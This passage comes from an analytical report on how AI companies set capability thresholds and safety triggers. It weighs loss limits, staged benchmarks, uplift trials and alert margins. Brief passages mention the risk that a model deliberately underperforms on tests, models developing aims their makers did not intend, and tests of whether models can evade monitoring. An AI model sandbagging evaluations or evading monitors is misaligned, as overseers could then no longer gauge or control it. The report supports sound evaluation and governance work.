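In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

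Embedded evaluators can improve both kinds of trigger. With scores, they can keep some test questions secret and check how often staff ran the test and how hard staff tried to draw out the model's abilities. With threat models, they can read the evidence that the company removed from its public report. Embedded evaluators probably help more with threat models, because outsiders could already run many of the tests themselves. METR, for example, could work out how close Anthropic was to its research threshold in August only because it had seen the private version of the report.

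Evaluators can't stop a company from rewording a threshold, but they can tell the public what the company knew about its models when it did so. The public then has to trust the evaluators, whom the company invited and whose reports it can partly redact. Evaluators also can't fix a weak argument. For example, full access to the company's files doesn't help much if nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack.

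### A limit on perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a measure that might avoid some of these problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own results on 22 November. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, built a wider proposal on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

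Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and before each one it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose two models predict how a sentence continues after "She put the kettle on to make", and each word is one token.

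| Next word | Probability from the weaker model | Probability from the stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| cup | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| of | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| tea | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 1.8 |

With a perplexity of 4, the weaker model is as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.60 for the stronger one.

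overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 percent between the first and the last of these. That is a small change in the number for such a large change in what the models could do, so a limit would have to be accurate to about the second decimal place.

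Perplexity has several advantages as a trigger. It doesn't saturate as a fixed set of questions does, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Testers measure it on the raw model, before the training that teaches the model to act as an assistant, so there are no tools or prompts to dispute and probably less risk that the model deliberately underperforms. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power doesn't account for. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order would not have covered them.

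### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious drawback is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage. Faisal reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

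| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, but not an upper one. So a company could treat a low loss as a warning that a model is strong, but it couldn't clear a model just because its loss is high.

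OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During those years OpenAI began to treat its models as High in biology, which a limit on loss alone would have given no reason to do. Loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3, the first generation that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security, so in that case the improvement in loss roughly coincided with the new classification. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss gains from reasoning.

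The second drawback Kaplan gives is that loss is easy to game. A developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. One way to do this could be to change how text is divided into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 120. Their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.975. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though neither model is better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but a developer could still raise the loss by leaving out training text that resembles the test.

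The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of models developing aims their makers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and here the limit might also make models more dangerous.

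Kaplan is right about a limit based on loss alone but acknowledges that Pachocki proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements". Both think companies should publish these measurements and slow down at agreed points. The harder problem for OpenAI is that nobody knows which dangers appear at which loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) explains that researchers can predict pretraining performance well but struggle to predict the abilities that come with it. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but without a threat model nobody can tell whether a limit at 0.70 would come too late or needlessly early.

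OpenAI's leaders partly recognise this, since they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they have not said where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh for an opening offer, but the proposal does not yet contain a commitment that anyone could break.

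Outsiders also couldn't check it yet. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and Anthropic uses different data and units. Kaplan notes that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, so a common limit would need a common test text. The curves may also contain errors. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has little text to test its models on, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its curve is partly a measurement artefact.

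Besides loss, Kaplan would track a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to the dangers that companies fear, but they are harder to verify. An embedded evaluator could check a loss figure by running the raw model on text that the company has never seen. But even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much faster the company's progress had become.

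## How can scores and causal models be combined in one trigger?

A company can use a cheap, repeatable test to decide when to look more closely at a model, and a causal threat model to decide which test to run and what result would be dangerous. Outsiders could then check the test result, and staff would need slower, more expensive methods only after that result triggered a closer look. Google DeepMind's framework already works partly like this, and researchers have proposed more complete versions.

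### From a bottleneck to a safeguard

In a staged trigger, analysts first use a threat model to find the bottleneck, then choose a benchmark to stand in for it and set an alert threshold below the score they consider dangerous. When a model crosses that threshold, the company starts a deeper study, such as an uplift trial, and uses the result to decide which safeguards the model needs.

These stages take different amounts of time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies can compare benchmark scores within days and test a bottleneck in a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a long stretch of an attack takes so many resources that the Forum suggests doing it periodically instead of for every model. The simulation can also help analysts interpret the bottleneck test. If novices start to succeed in the simulation with a model that scores 60 on the bottleneck test, analysts have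 some evidence that the dangerous level is near 60.

In its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind already promised a buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing. Under version 3.1, when a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. If they find the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold.

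That is reasonable if the test turned out to be easier than its designers thought. But Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. Staff with a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then work mainly on justifying the dismissal. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing a test, so that nobody debates them once the results are in. A company could also decide at the design stage what evidence would justify moving an alert.

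The trigger also needs a rule for inconclusive studies. For example, a company could clear a model only if the whole confidence interval for the uplift is below the dangerous level, and otherwise keep the safeguards on. If the dangerous level were a doubling of novices' success rate, the company would have kept the safeguards on after the Active Site trial, because the interval for the core tasks went up to 2.62 times. If the company instead required a statistically significant gain before adding safeguards, it would have added none based on the same data.

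A staged trigger can still miss anything the threat model leaves out. The Forum points out that companies usually test one model at a time, while an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to work out the details. Together they might overcome a bottleneck that neither could alone. Testers could partly address this by letting the new model use the best publicly available models.

### Matching the safeguards to the score

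An alert doesn't show how strong the safeguards have to be. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), nearly all from SaferAI, propose that companies measure both danger and safeguards. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a benchmark score. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as how often people trick a model into giving forbidden help. The researchers connect the two through a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed.

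In their fictional example, if a model reaches 60 percent on Cybench, the company must protect the model's weights at level 3 of RAND's security scale to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. Any two of the score, the security level and the accepted chance of damage determine the third. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a tolerance of 1 percent a year.

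| Benchmark score | Yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4% | 75% |
| 70% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 25% | 96% |

If the best available safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk, the company can't go beyond a score of 70 percent until it has better ones. Campos and colleagues would have it pause development at that point. They expect this to be the usual situation, because companies have few ways to reduce the most serious risks and will mainly be able to change how capable the model is.

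The middle column has to come from a causal threat model. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which task a model would have to complete to raise the probability of a particular attack by ten percentage points. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks would be tied to real-world risk from the start. But they acknowledge that such quantitative links are still hard to make, and SaferAI's later attempt with existing cyber benchmarks produced very wide ranges.

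Control indicators are also only proxies. If a safeguard blocks 90 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting through at least once. So the company needs a threat model to interpret its safeguard tests too, one that covers how persistent attackers are and whether the company would ban them after the first few attempts.

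Companies rarely connect the two kinds of indicator. Stelling and colleagues describe a framework that scores each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards but sets no limit for the post-safeguard score. The company could have turned that score into a control indicator just by adding one.

### Warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed adding warning levels between Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. The post was a response to Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Fable 5 while judging the model to be below CB-2.

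The post argues that a threshold like CB-2 makes it too easy to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it. To show that a model has crossed it, a company needs evidence that the model can help with nearly the whole process of developing a weapon, which nobody can ethically test from start to finish. The company only has to point to one missing or uncertain part to show the opposite, which biases the decision even if everyone involved is honest.

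The author would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add levels based on partial progress at particular bottlenecks. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how long a task takes in an uplift trial or how often people have to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to which results require stronger safeguards. If a model produced such a result, staff would have to justify not adding the safeguards.

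For example, Anthropic could have decided before testing Mythos 5 to apply safeguards if teams using it could do more than 30 working days of planning in 16 hours. The crop protection plans, which graders estimated at 40 to 95 days' work, would then have triggered the safeguards without any argument about whether the model was really creative. The 30-day figure is invented, and the post leaves the choice of levels to people with more expertise.

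The levels would also be hard to put in order, because a model could make progress towards CB-2 without becoming more useful to a novice. Separate warning levels for each threat pathway would probably work better than a single scale from CB-1 to CB-2.

Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels are similar to the LessWrong proposal but serve a different purpose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help with attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm, while the proposal covers partial progress towards the worst attacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability. Setting measurable warning levels in advance would reduce that reliance.

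### A laboratory trial every six months

Benchmarks calibrated against an old trial gradually become misleading, because newer models may help people in ways the trial didn't capture. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which METR published in February 2026, proposes running uplift trials about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean. Between trials, companies would still run the benchmarks on every new model. The post gives the personal views of someone who helped run the Active Site trial.

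The main reason for separating trials from releases is that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

The trial cost $1.9 million. The post estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research tasks, cost $2.9 million. Companies can reuse a benchmark, which should make it much cheaper per model, but within months models outperform the experts on most biology benchmarks, which then can no longer rule out danger. Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at the same price, and several companies could split the cost.

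According to the post, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than finding money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, though the next one should be quicker to prepare. Trials with experts would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success on a new research problem is difficult to define.

Even a successful trial gives only a rough calibration. Suppose a trial of Active Site's size found that a model raised the success rate from 6.6 to 21.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that 15-point increase would run from about 4 to 26 points. If the dangerous level were 20 points, the trial couldn't show whether the model had reached it. Analysts could combine several trials for a more precise estimate, but the models might change a lot in the meantime.

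*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also warns that slow studies based on expert judgement may become impractical as progress accelerates. The automated tests it calls for would be quick enough, but someone would still have to check them occasionally against people's actual performance.

### If a release can't be undone

The proposal in METR's post depends on releases being at least partly reversible. If a trial finds that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, the company can tighten them for everyone who uses its service. A somewhat higher risk may therefore be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if the possible harm is too great or the next trial is too far away. The Forum adds that reversibility mostly helps with risks that grow gradually, not with sudden, severe harm.

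A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards afterwards, so the deeper study has to come before the release. The developer also has to allow for improvements that others make to the model later. Suppose better tools and further training could raise a published model's score by 0.25 points a month for two years. The score would rise by 6 points, so on the day of release it would have to be more than 6 points below the dangerous level, even if the developer never trained another model.

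Theft can make a closed release irreversible too. Anthropic has doubts about keeping Mythos 5 from a determined state, so a threat model about state-backed teams shouldn't assume the company could always tighten the safeguards later.

### How far below danger to put the alert

An alert has to go off early enough for the company to finish its safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. If r is how fast the index rises each month, T is the number of months between tests and B is the number of months it takes to build the safeguards, the smallest safe margin is:

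margin = r × (T + B)

Suppose a company's best model gains 1.5 points a month on a capability index, the company tests every three months, and its safeguards take four months to build. In the worst case, the model crosses the alert threshold just after a test. The company finds out three months later and needs another four months to build the safeguards. The model gains 10.5 points in those seven months, so the alert threshold must be at least 10.5 points below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is 160, the threshold can be no higher than 149.5.

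If progress then doubles to 3 points a month, the same margin lasts only three and a half months.

| Situation | Months from crossing the alert to having safeguards | Margin needed | Result with a 10.5-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 points a month | 7 | 10.5 points | Ready just in time |
| 3 points a month | 7 | 21 points | 3.5 months late |
| 3 points a month, with monthly tests | 5 | 15 points | 1.5 months late |
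| 3 points a month, with safeguards already built | 3 | 9 points | Ready in time |

Testing more often helps, but even continuous testing would leave the company half a month late, because the safeguards take four months to build. Building them in advance solves the problem in this example. METR's post also recommends this, partly because the extra time lets companies refine their safeguards to block fewer legitimate questions. METR's October estimate for Anthropic makes doubled progress a realistic case to plan for.

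The deeper study also takes time. At the original pace, a two-month trial would raise the necessary margin to 13.5 points if the company waited for the result before starting work on safeguards. If it started the trial and the safeguards work together when the alert went off, 10.5 points would still be enough. The company would then start building the safeguards on the alert alone and use the study's result to decide whether to switch them on.

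The calculation assumes steady progress and exact scores. If scores can be 2 points too low and users may later find prompts or tools that add another 3 points, the margin has to grow from 10.5 to 15.5. A new model could also gain 12 points at once and cross the whole margin. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend testing repeatedly during training, both at fixed intervals and after set increases in effective computing power.

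Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes its buffer inadequate. It doesn't say how large the buffer is or what pace of progress the buffer was designed for, so outsiders can't tell when it has become inadequate.

### If the benchmark saturates first

In the example, a test that stops distinguishing between models at an index level of 155 can still set off an alert at 149.5, but it can't show how close a later model is to 160. If the test saturates at 148, no score on it can show that a model has reached the alert threshold.

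Bova and colleagues studied this problem with a mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and gave each part of the scale a test sensitivity, meaning how readily the tests detect that level of danger. If the sensitivity is a constant k over a distance d beyond the dangerous level, the chance of never detecting that an AI system has crossed it is:

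chance of missing the crossing = e^(−kd)

With a dangerous level of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.5 up to level 10, the chance is about 8 percent. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 41 percent. If the dangerous level is then 8, where the tests are weak, it is about 82 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a company shouldn't put all its effort into tests near the current frontier. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing these with tests for more severe dangers.

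When a benchmark is about to saturate, evaluators can run the old and new tests on the same models and compare the results to estimate the alert threshold for the new test. This works only while the old test still distinguishes between the models. If no replacement is ready, the safest rule is to treat saturation as an alert, because the company can no longer use the score to rule out danger. The company would then have to start the deeper study or keep precautionary safeguards on. This rule should only be temporary, because every later model would set off the same alert.

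### Who sets the dangerous level

Campos and colleagues think that in principle regulators should decide, through a democratic process, how large a yearly chance of catastrophe to accept. Threat modellers and evaluators would then work out which test result corresponds to that chance. At present companies do both, and often reveal how much risk they accept only through the safeguards they choose.

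Experts could estimate how much a given uplift would raise risk before a trial is run, as the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues did when they linked a fivefold uplift to a rough doubling of outbreak risk. If a regulator had decided that no model may double that risk, a fivefold uplift would be the dangerous level. Evaluators could then look for the benchmark scores that correspond to that uplift.

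Frontier Model Forum members are beginning to agree on a core biosafety threshold, according to a Forum issue brief. But the companies still interpret their own evidence, and the Forum's account of testing methods gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need more safeguards.

Regulators could standardise how companies report that evidence. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) says companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends a standard format for uplift results and a named response for each capability threshold. A standard format would prevent some simple errors, such as reading an odds ratio as a gain in accuracy.

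GovAI also wants companies to report how well their safeguards withstand attempted misuse, and to set up procedures for monitoring and escalating biological risks after release. Evaluations should also cover trusted-access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that the public doesn't get. Filters can make a model safe enough for the public, but the model can still pose a substantial risk if a malicious actor gains access to a trusted user's account.

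Companies could also all use the same first stage of a trigger. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, proposes combining a varied set of benchmarks into a simple measure of capability, meant to identify models advanced enough to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. Regulators could use this measure to decide which models need closer study, and could update the benchmarks without changing the law. They would still need separate tests for specialised models.

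SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop some of those tests, for biological threats, as part of a consortium that also includes SaferAI and GovAI. It had already won a similar contract from the US government, so the EU and the US may end up with comparable tests.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 showed how little infrastructure exists for making such decisions deliberately. It also argues that an improvised response would be more dangerous in biology, where the risk is harder to measure than in cyber security. An agreed test and response would help, but if every company relied on the same test, they would all miss the same dangers. Regulators could reduce this problem by standardising reporting and responses but requiring at least two independently designed tests of each bottleneck.
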